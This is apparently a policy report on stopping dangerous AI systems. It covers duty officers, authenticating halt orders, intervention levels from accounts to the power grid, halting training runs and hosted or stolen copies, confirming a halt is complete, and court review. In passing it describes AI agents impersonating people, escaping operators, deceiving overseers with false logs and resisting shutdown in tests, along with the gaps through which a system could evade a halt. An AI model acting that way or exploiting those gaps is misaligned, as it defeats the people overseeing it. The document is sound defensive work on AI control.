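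*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but someone still needs the authority to order the shutdown.

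### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Three years earlier, OpenAI's directors had learned that a formal power can fail when most of the company opposes its use. They sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company, and could remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, by a simple majority. Investors had no vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a video call, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki.

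On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return and staff wanted to know what he had done. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the decision to remove him was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. The directors offered no fuller explanation.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at the company.

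On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. By evening, more than 700 of about 770 had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the removal three days before and now said he regretted it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

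WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. They still lost because nearly the whole staff could leave together for a company that already had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to survive without Altman.

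Altman's removal does not show that a board is unable to order a safety halt. WilmerHale found that the removal did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Safety was not entirely absent, however, since Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The board never asked anyone to stop a model, so the episode did not test whether engineers would comply. A pause needs a few people to cooperate for a few hours, whereas the removal needed hundreds of people to accept a new leader indefinitely, at some loss to themselves.

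Staff took about three days to unite behind the letter. A one-day pause would end before such resistance could form, but an eighteen-day halt like Fable's would leave plenty of time for it. A board that expects a long halt should therefore explain its reasons to staff and its main partners on the first day. Employees may also be more sympathetic to a halt than they were then. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 people at four leading developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of them. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a share sale, though.

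### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms have had longer than AI companies to work out who may stop a machine. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, prepared new software for the morning of 1 August 2012, but a technician installed it on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off an old program, unused since 2003, that no longer registered when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It first put its loss at $440 million, but the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

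The SEC's order of October 2013 describes several chances Knight had to stop sooner. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old program on those servers as well.

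Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required firms with direct access to the market to control this kind of risk. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight | A counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks that block orders above preset limits or that look like errors | No adequate check at the last point before orders left the firm; a $2 million limit on one account did not block anything | Automatic limits on a model's outside connections and use of credentials |
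| Written controls and supervisory procedures | No rule that a second technician check new software, and no guidance for staff on responding to a serious malfunction | A second engineer checks each test's isolation; written instructions say when to pause |
| Regular review of whether the controls work | Reviews that gave too little attention to how the order system might malfunction | Tests of the power to stop, including out of hours |
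| Yearly certification by the chief executive | A certificate that did not state that the controls met the rule | The chief executive certifies that someone on duty can stop every running model |

The rule lets each firm decide who may disconnect the system. European rules for automated trading, in force since 2018, go further. A firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its compliance staff must always have access to that function or be able to reach someone who does.

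Knight had no instructions for responding to a serious failure, even though its own money was at stake and its staff could in principle watch the losses grow. An AI developer has less reason to prepare, because much of the harm may fall on other people, as it did on Hugging Face, and the developer's screens don't show that harm in dollars. This is a fairly strong argument for legally requiring developers to prepare.

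### A duty officer on every shift

The simplest remedy is to have a named duty officer and a deputy on every shift. The officer could pause any model or training run for up to 24 hours without asking anyone. At OpenAI, this would mean assigning the decision to one job title instead of saying "those teams are expected to pause." The deputy should work in another place and on another phone network, for the same reasons that apply to government successors. Both should report to the board's safety committee rather than to a research or product manager, who would be judging a decision that had delayed their own work.

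The developer should also publish a phone number for the duty officer. In the hospital case, a warning the supplier sent through a customer service form would probably not have reached the right person before Monday.

Officers who stop a model need protection most when the decision turns out to be wrong. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees in safety roles for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to deal with it. But a company could argue that it had punished an officer for stopping the model, not for reporting the danger. Anthropic's policy on noncompliance has the same limit. In early 2026 Anthropic widened its reporting channels and added a way to ask informally about possible violations. These changes help people who want to raise a concern more than people who have already acted on one.

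American rules for offshore drilling, tightened after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, come closer to what is needed. Anyone on a rig may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and everyone else must comply immediately. Only the person with ultimate authority over the work can restart it, and they must record the decision in writing.

An AI law could copy most of this. It could protect any officer who honestly believed there was a danger and noted the evidence at the time, even if the alarm was false. Besides dismissing an officer, a manager can quietly cut their bonus or leave them off the next project. The law could therefore require the company, for a year after a stop, to prove to the safety committee that any such decision had another cause.

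### Overruling the officer and telling the government

Somebody must be able to overrule a mistaken stop, and at most companies that will be the chief executive. The law could require the model to stay off until the chief executive writes a reason, which could be as short as two sentences, naming the evidence that showed the alarm was false. The safety committee would get a copy. If OpenAI's on-call staff had needed to write down why they let the test run on 27 June, they might have asked colleagues about the message channel. But people learn to fill in such forms without thinking, so an outside auditor should check some of them against the logs.

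The developer should also have to phone the government within about two hours and say which model is involved, what has stopped, whether copies may be running elsewhere, and whom to call back. The published policies are much vaguer. Google "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but sets no deadline. OpenAI promises to meet whatever deadlines the law sets. Yet companies can disclose findings quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) told the public about a worrying finding on the Astra model the day after the company reached it.

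The duty to report should start with a serious alert that staff cannot explain, whether or not anyone stops the model. If the company had to make a phone call only after a stop, an officer who wanted to avoid trouble would have a reason not to stop the model. After June, a developer might also fear that reporting a small problem would lead to a worldwide halt. A law could ease that fear by barring officials from ordering a halt because of the report alone while the developer's own pause covers the danger.

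### Cost, false alarms and internal disputes

Keeping an officer on duty around the clock is fairly cheap. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes just over four people working forty hours each, or five allowing for holidays and illness. Adding a deputy to every shift brings the total to ten people. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, they would cost $5 million a year, a tenth of the $50 million that a single day's halt cost in the earlier example. The monitoring they need to decide when to act is likely to cost far more. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

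False alarms are the more serious objection, and the problem grows with the number of people who can stop a model. Suppose each of them does so wrongly once in five years, and each mistaken pause lasts four hours. Ten officers would then cause two mistaken pauses a year, or eight hours of lost running time. All 3,000 employees of a company would cause 600 pauses and 2,400 lost hours, more than a quarter of the year if every pause hit the same model. One proposal for a government-led AI project would let any member of staff trigger a first halt, which suits a small project better than a large company. A reasonable compromise is to let engineers stop their own runs and let anyone call the duty officer, who must either pause the model or write down why not.

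Staff could also misuse the power in internal disputes. Chips are scarce, so one team might gain by stopping another's training run. Someone who opposed a release might exaggerate a log entry the night before the launch to delay it. Using officers who belong to neither team makes misuse over chips less likely, and requiring a different officer to order any second pause on the same evidence limits how long one opponent can delay a release. Some cases will remain unclear, because an officer who sincerely thinks the company is reckless will interpret an ambiguous alert differently from one who doesn't. The 24-hour limit keeps the harm from such a mistake tolerable, and the company can still discipline someone if it can show that they invented the danger.

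Managers could abuse the arrangement too, by choosing officers who never stop anything. Having the safety committee appoint and dismiss the officers would help, but they would still have an interest in the share price. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are said to be preparing to go public at trillion-dollar valuations, and an officer with a large holding could lose a lot of money by halting the company's main product in the month its shares went on sale. Outside officers with no shares would avoid this conflict, but for their first few months they would be worse at telling a real break-in from a badly configured test.

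## Carrying out the order on training runs, hosted models and copies

After someone signs a halt order, other people still have to stop the model. In the hospital case this took 30 hours, mostly because a cloud company running a second copy did not answer. If the developer has a duty officer on every shift, the order at least reaches someone who can act on it. The officer first has to find out whether the order is genuine.

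### Checking an order at midnight

A message telling the officer to shut down the company's main product could come from the government, from attackers who want to disable the AI tools that defenders are using against them, or from an AI system. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes two incidents in which agents posed as people, in one case as the administrator of a website. A familiar voice on the phone is weak evidence of who is calling, because software can now imitate voices.

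Ordinary cryptography solves most of the problem of confirming that a halt order is genuine, if both sides set it up beforehand. The office that orders halts keeps a secret key and uses it to add a digital signature to each order. The signature is a string of characters that nobody without the key could produce for that exact text. The developer keeps the matching public key on a computer with no network connection and can check the signature there in seconds. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or someone could resend an old order from a drill.

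Someone might steal the secret key, so the officer should also phone the government on a number recorded in advance, never one given in the message. The FRONTIER Act would give officials three people to call at each large developer. Developers need a similar list of officials.

The officer also has to decide whether to pause while checking the order. On the figures used earlier, a needless one-hour pause would cost about $2 million, and a one-hour delay in a real emergency about $200 million, so the officer should pause first if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the order is genuine and the danger real. But attackers will send more forgeries if they know developers pause before checking. Developers could limit an unverified pause to one hour and refuse a second one without a valid signature. Messages lifting a halt need stricter checks, because a forged one could restart a dangerous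 model.

Ordinary channels may also be unsafe, because an intruder with as much access as OpenAI's agents had in July might read staff email. The officer and the government therefore need a paper contact list, and phones and accounts that do not depend on the company's login system. If these fail, an official can take the order to the company's office, provided that somebody there knows to expect this and can check the official's identity.

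### Who controls each level

The developer cannot always carry out the order alone. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divide the possible ways to stop an AI system into levels, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let a model act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of it. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an engineer can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

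The table applies their approach to six levels.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Developer, or another company selling access | Suspend one customer or cancel one agent's passwords | Suspend all customers |
| Model service | Developer, or a cloud company with its own copy | Switch off the model's tools | Stop all answers |
| Cloud | Cloud company | End one customer's jobs | Stop a whole cluster of chips |
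| Network | Internet companies and the data centre's operator | Block one address | Cut every connection to a site |
| Facility | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building |
| Grid | Utility or grid operator | Disconnect one site | Cut off an area |

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking addresses or restricting access could stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures, coordinated by more organisations. In the hospital case, if criminals were directing the agents through twenty accounts, the developer could suspend the accounts within minutes. The criminals might open new ones the same evening, but the suspensions would allow time to prepare a full halt.

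Commercial tools for narrow stops already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials that agents need, and the company says the block holds even if an agent tries to evade it. That claim is plausible for credentials the product manages, but less so for a password an agent has stolen elsewhere.

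### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
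| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
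| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet companies, exchanges and the operator of a shared data centre | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves to computers outside the United States |

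Forcing network companies to disconnect a site comes after shutting the building down, even though it sounds milder, because it depends on more companies. One operator can shut down a building, but isolating it means reaching every company with a cable into it. If there are eight such companies and each has a 95 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that all eight do is 66 per cent.

Officials would reach the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues think those steps could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because an intruder had turned the developer's own systems against it, or because nobody could agree quickly enough that control had been lost. On the problem of agreement, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that no clear thresholds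 exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

These failures would tend to occur together, because a capable system could deceive the people responsible for stopping it and feed them false monitoring data. Multiplying four small probabilities would therefore understate the chance that officials will need the last step.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little, because the firm's revenue would probably fall below the bill's $500 million threshold.

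### How fast could officials cut the power?

The white paper's main legal claim is that if the government decided tomorrow to stop an AI system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the system might have copied itself elsewhere.

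Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly set the law aside if civilisation were at stake. They seem right to worry more about a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where the utility's lawyers would still expect proper authority. Their criticism that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision is slightly less fair. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to build the means of stopping a model, and would require officials to check that it had stopped. The criticism applies better to utilities, network companies and operators of shared data centres, which the bill does much less to cover.

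Even a lawful power cut might not stop the model. In summer 2025, a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, forced data centres there to run on diesel generators for four or five days, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*. The county has about 4,700 such generators. In the hospital case, generators like these could have kept the model running past the attackers' Monday morning deadline, even if the utility had disconnected the data centre on Thursday evening, as soon as the supplier traced the attack. Not every site could run this long. Most operators told Virginia's legislative researchers that nearly all their recent outages had lasted one to five hours, so few have tested their generators for days at a time.

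Officials would therefore also have to stop the generators, or the trucks that refuel them, and would need legal authority to do so. When a data centre in the same area ran on backup generators for almost 24 hours, the head of Virginia's environmental regulator said the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions", according to Northern Virginia Magazine. He was talking about pollution rules during a power failure, so other agencies may have powers that his lacks.

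Federal energy officials have recently been moving data centres onto their backup generators. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports a July instruction meant to leave more power for air conditioning. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that lets an electricity distributor direct large customers to switch to backup power if necessary. Officials can evidently get a data centre off the grid fairly quickly when electricity is short, but its chips keep running on backup power.

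Some new sites will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Developers may never build all of it, since several of the projects have run into trouble.

A sudden disconnection could also harm other electricity users. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, so losing a lot of demand at once can disrupt the voltage for everyone else. On 22 July 2026, sites using 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid in northern Virginia. PJM, the grid operator there, called it the largest such event in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements after 3.8 GW of load*). PJM is considering rules that would make data centres stay connected through disturbances. An emergency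 disconnection would need an exception to such rules, and grid operators would want to carry it out in stages.

Contracts could fill part of the legal gap. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or cut it in an emergency such as a heatwave. A city could extend that clause to AI emergencies and on-site generators, so nobody would have to ask a judge for a new kind of order. This would work best for sites that still need approval, because operators of existing sites have little reason to accept the clause.

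### Stopping a training run

A training run is usually the easiest of the three to stop, because it runs on a large group of chips the developer already controls. The order should still specify what happens in the first few minutes. If the model is using tools during reinforcement learning, engineers should immediately cut off those tools and its network access. They can then let the software save a final checkpoint, which preserves the work and the state of the model when the trouble occurred.

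Waiting for the next scheduled checkpoint would save little money. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $3 each an hour and saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping at a random moment wastes half an hour's work on average, or about $150,000. Saving that amount is a poor reason to leave a possibly dangerous model running with its tools connected. But in pretraining, where the model only processes text and takes no actions, waiting an hour would usually do no harm.

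Engineers also have to make sure that the run stays stopped. Hardware faults are so common in large clusters that the software often restarts a failed run automatically from its latest checkpoint. If someone kills the run without turning this feature off, it may resume a few minutes later. Other jobs may be using earlier checkpoints to run tests or generate data. The order should therefore cover every run that starts from the same checkpoints, or the developer could resume the work under another name.

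To preserve evidence, someone has to suspend automatic deletion on the first day, because developers routinely delete old logs and checkpoints to free storage. Investigators will want the record of what the model attempted, the passwords it used, and the messages it exchanged with other agents. Cutting the power first could destroy data held only in the chips' memory, which is another reason to disconnect the network before cutting the power. Staff should copy the evidence to storage that neither the model nor the team under investigation can alter.

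Saved checkpoints also need to be secured, since each is a working model. OpenAI locked away the weights of its research models in July, and a halt order could require the same. A sensible rule would be that unlocking the checkpoints takes two people from different teams.

At $3 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost

100,000 × $3 × 24 = $7.2 million a day.

Chip prices vary with the model of chip and the length of the contract, so $3 is a working figure. The cost would be $4.8 million a day at $2 and $12 million at $5. An eighteen-day halt at $3 would cost about $130 million. The developer can reduce this by giving the chips other work, if the order allows it. These estimates leave out the cost of releasing the model late, which could easily be larger. Even so, the $7.2 million daily cost at $3 is about a seventh of the $50 million assumed earlier for halting a public model for a day, and no customers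 lose a service they rely on.

### Stopping a hosted model in several places

A developer may offer the same model through its own service and through several cloud companies, each running it on its own machines. An order addressed only to the developer leaves the cloud companies unsure whether they must obey a request from a business partner. The authority should name every company that runs a copy and send the order to all of them at the same time.

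The halt will then take as long as the slowest company takes to comply. In the hospital case, if the government had reached the cloud company's own duty officer when it delivered the order on Sunday morning, and the work had taken four hours, the halt would have been complete by 14:00, with nineteen hours to spare. Reaching each company directly requires an up-to-date list of who is running the model. Developers will be reluctant to hand over customer lists, but they could deposit an encrypted copy that officials can open only with a signed order.

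Private deployments are harder to halt because a bank or defence contractor may run a model on its own machines to keep its data in-house, and the developer may be unable to switch that copy off. The developer can write a duty to stop into the licence, along with a phone number that somebody answers at night. It can also supply the model in a form that needs a new digital key every day, so that withholding the key stops the model within a day even if the customer does nothing. A customer with full control of the machines might get around the key requirement, and so might an agent that had taken them over.

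Some researchers want to build the control into the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence. The think tank says versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic. They give hardware controls their lowest rating for technical readiness, the one for measures without working prototypes, and give data centre controls their highest. Licensed chips would also attract attackers, who could switch off hospitals' computers along with everyone else's if they gained control of the licences. For the next few years, stopping private copies will probably depend on data centre operators.

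### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent users

A halt could seriously harm some customers, such as hospitals and utilities. One answer is to exempt them, but the company would then have to know who qualifies. In June, Anthropic could not establish who qualified by nationality. An exemption could also protect the attackers. In the hospital case, they are stealing passwords from hospitals' suppliers, so they might well be able to pass as an exempt customer.

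Moving these users to an older model is usually better. The bill's graduated scheme allows for this, and Anthropic did something similar when it sent some of Fable's requests to Claude Opus 4.8. But the older model must be ready to run, and many customers may need it at once after the halt. Suppose the halted model handled 100 units of work and the developer has spare chips for 30. If hospitals and utilities account for four units, the developer can serve them all, but only if it has a list that puts them first. Without a list, the first customers to reconnect will take the capacity, and they may be the ones with the best automated software.

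An older model may also share the fault. Developers often reuse training data and methods, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on its predecessor. Running the fallback without internet access or other tools reduces the risk from a shared fault, but makes the fallback less useful to a hospital whose system depends on those tools. A model from a different company is less likely to have the same fault, but customers would have to connect and test it beforehand.

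Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself cause damage. The agent might be halfway through changing a utility's settings, or have cancelled one order for medicine without placing the replacement. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Engineers at such plants decide in advance which valves should close and which should open if the controls fail. Customers with critical work could do the same for their agents by specifying a safe state for each task and keeping a way to reach it without the model. For some tasks that means paper forms and extra staff, which hospitals already use when their records systems fail. Customers will also need staff who remember how to do these tasks by hand.

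### Open weights, stolen copies and servers abroad

A domestic order can reach only people and machines under the government's authority. Even a developer that wants to obey cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The government can ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, which would slow new users but do little to stop existing ones. A developer cannot withdraw stolen weights either, but at first only the thieves may have them, so a quick investigation could still find most of the copies.

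If an American company owns the servers abroad, an order to the company may be enough. Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in June. If a foreign company owns them, officials can only ask that company or its government for help, and they will need evidence that a machine on foreign soil is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing the president's senior security advisers found that they needed proper attribution to shape an international response. A foreign government might also suspect that the request was meant to damage a competitor.

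Finding the machines is difficult because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues point out that many more places could run a dangerous system than could have trained it, and that these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing rogue systems through their internet addresses, but warn that finding them could be "effectively impossible". They also want cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to check customers' identities more strictly, which would make it harder for a system to rent new machines or earn money to pay for them.

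These measures need to be in place before the copies spread. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They think firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible measures.

The remaining options are desperate. Vermeer, in a RAND paper of November 2025, examined three ways the United States might act alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. These were a shutdown of the global internet, specialised AI built to fight the rogue system, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area. A pulse or an internet shutdown would do far more harm to hospitals than most of the incidents that might lead officials to consider one. Either would also cut the communications officials were using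 to coordinate the response.

Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that the second kind calls for investment in resilience beforehand. Some resilience measures can also be taken during a crisis. In the hospital case, the suppliers could change the stolen passwords and disconnect their most important systems over the weekend. That would protect the hospitals from every copy of the model, including copies that no government can find.

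### Showing that the stop is complete

Officials need to know when the halt has worked, and a developer's email saying so is weak evidence. They can start with the list of known copies. For each copy, a named person should record when it stopped, and someone outside the company should send it a test request and confirm that it returns an error. Staff should also cancel the passwords that the model's agents were using and check for programs still carrying out instructions the agents gave before the halt.

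Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, as Gruetzemacher notes, so inspectors should rely where possible on evidence that the model could not have altered. A cloud company's billing meter and a data centre's electricity meter are both useful but can miss a small copy. If a model ran on 64 chips in a building with 100,000, switching it off would change the building's power use by less than 0.1 per cent. To find copies that small, inspectors can examine the records of individual jobs. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as technically ready, so the main obstacles are a lack of legal authority and trained people.

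Searching for copies that are not on the list takes longer. Engineers can search storage for files that match the model's weights, but even a slight change to the weights prevents an exact match, so they also need to look for files of similar size and structure. They should check test systems and abandoned projects too. OpenAI found its last running checkpoint ten days after it began stopping the July tests, even though it was searching its own machines and had strong reason to be thorough.

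The victims can provide a separate check. If the suppliers in the hospital case see no new logins after the halt, that is encouraging, although an agent could be waiting.

A lack of alerts from a monitoring system is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it may seem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, it missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a hidden copy is still running, and a search has a 50 per cent chance of finding such a copy. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy is running falls only to about 11 per cent. Three independent searches of that quality that found nothing would lower it to 3 per cent, but three searches by the same team using the same logs would lower it much less.

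Officials should certify each fact separately. They might state that all fourteen known copies had stopped by 13:40, that searches of the developer's storage and two cloud companies found no others, and that they have no reliable information about copies abroad. The order should automatically cover any copy found later, so that the engineer who finds it can stop it without further approval.

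## Time limits, court review and the decision to restart

Once inspectors confirm that the last known copy is off, somebody has to decide how long the model stays off. The official who ordered the halt should not decide this alone. That official acted on little evidence and without hearing from the company. The excuse for both was a lack of time, and that excuse gets weaker every day. Officials also have little reason to end a halt early, since they would get far more blame for a restart that went wrong than for a needless extra week.

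### Powers that expire and powers that persist

Securities law offers a good model. Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days without a hearing. In a wider market emergency, it can impose or suspend trading rules for the same period. It can extend those emergency orders if it finds that the emergency continues, but not beyond 30 calendar days in total. In September 2008 the SEC used this power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in about 800 financial companies. It extended the ban once, and the ban lasted just under three weeks.

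Officials can get around a short time limit by issuing the same order again. In the 1970s the SEC kept a Canadian mining company's shares from trading for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not issue consecutive orders based on the same facts. An AI law should explicitly include the same rule.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has worked much less well. An expiry date does little if the person who used the power can also renew it. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which takes only a signature. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress could end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto, until a Supreme Court decision in 1983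 made such votes invalid. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end an emergency on the Mexican border, but President Donald Trump vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed time limits on emergency powers used after terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two, and Congress could then continue the emergency for two months by a simple majority. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. From about the seventh month, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against renewal.

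David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, replied that Ackerman trusted legislators too much and judges too little. Frightened legislators tend to vote together. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 to 1. The law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge doubted that a special regime for emergencies would stay separate from ordinary law.

For AI, the proposal could also end a halt too early, because a company would need to win over only a small minority of legislators. Votes in Congress on one company's product would also invite a challenge under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without a trial. But Ackerman's main idea, that an emergency should get harder to continue over time, does not require legislators to make the decision.

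### Acting first and hearing the owner afterwards

Chicago's health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold store were rotten and demanded that the storage company hand them over to be destroyed. The company refused, so the city stopped deliveries to and from the building. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the city did not have to hold a hearing before destroying the food. The Court reasoned that bad food could make people ill in the meantime, and that the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

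An AI pause destroys nothing, so acting before a hearing is easier to justify than it was in the poultry case. But the company's losses grow every day, which makes the later hearing more urgent. The closest precedent is probably *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a power to stop a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The law gave inspectors a fairly specific standard, and a mine operator could get an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days.

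A hearing may come too late to be useful. New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but objected that the trainer could have served all of it before anyone ruled on his case. Nine years later, in *FDIC v. Mallen*, the Court allowed a suspended bank official to wait up to 90 days for a decision, partly because a grand jury had already found probable cause to charge him with a crime. The more independent scrutiny an order gets beforehand, the longer the hearing can wait, so an AI halt that one official orders overnight, without any such scrutiny, should get a hearing quickly.

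Officials cannot skip the hearing required before they act just by mentioning national security. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains this rule in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Unless officials can show a particular need for urgency, they must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material they rely on, and let it reply, at least in writing. Lin's example of urgency is a suspected terrorist group that could move its money before the government froze it. An AI agent spreading to new machines would be a similar case.

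After an AI halt, the company should get the unclassified evidence within a day. A lawyer and an engineer with security clearances should see the rest. The company's engineers also need to examine the model on an isolated machine so they can speak at the hearing about whether the alarm was real. The judge should be able to narrow the order, for example by letting the model answer questions while its agents stay off.

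### Free speech and property

A developer could argue that a halt restricts speech. American appeals courts have treated source code as expression since about 2000, and users have a right to receive information. An order that stops all future output also resembles a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which judges are especially reluctant to allow.

The case against treating AI models as speech is that nobody reads model weights for their message, and no person chooses the words a model produces. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. An agent that steals passwords is also doing something different from expressing an opinion.

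The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 suggests how judges might handle a halt. It upheld a law that would shut the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but asked only whether it served an important interest unrelated to the content of that speech and burdened speech no more than necessary. A short halt to prevent hacking would probably pass that test. A halt imposed because officials disliked a model's political answers would face a much stricter test and should fail.

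Property claims look weaker because, although the government must pay when it takes private property for public use, courts rarely treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer whose model was off for eighteen days would therefore have a hard case, though a stronger one if officials had seized the weights. Legislators could still choose to compensate companies for wrongful halts. That would be fairer, but officials might hesitate to order a necessary halt if the money came from their own budget.

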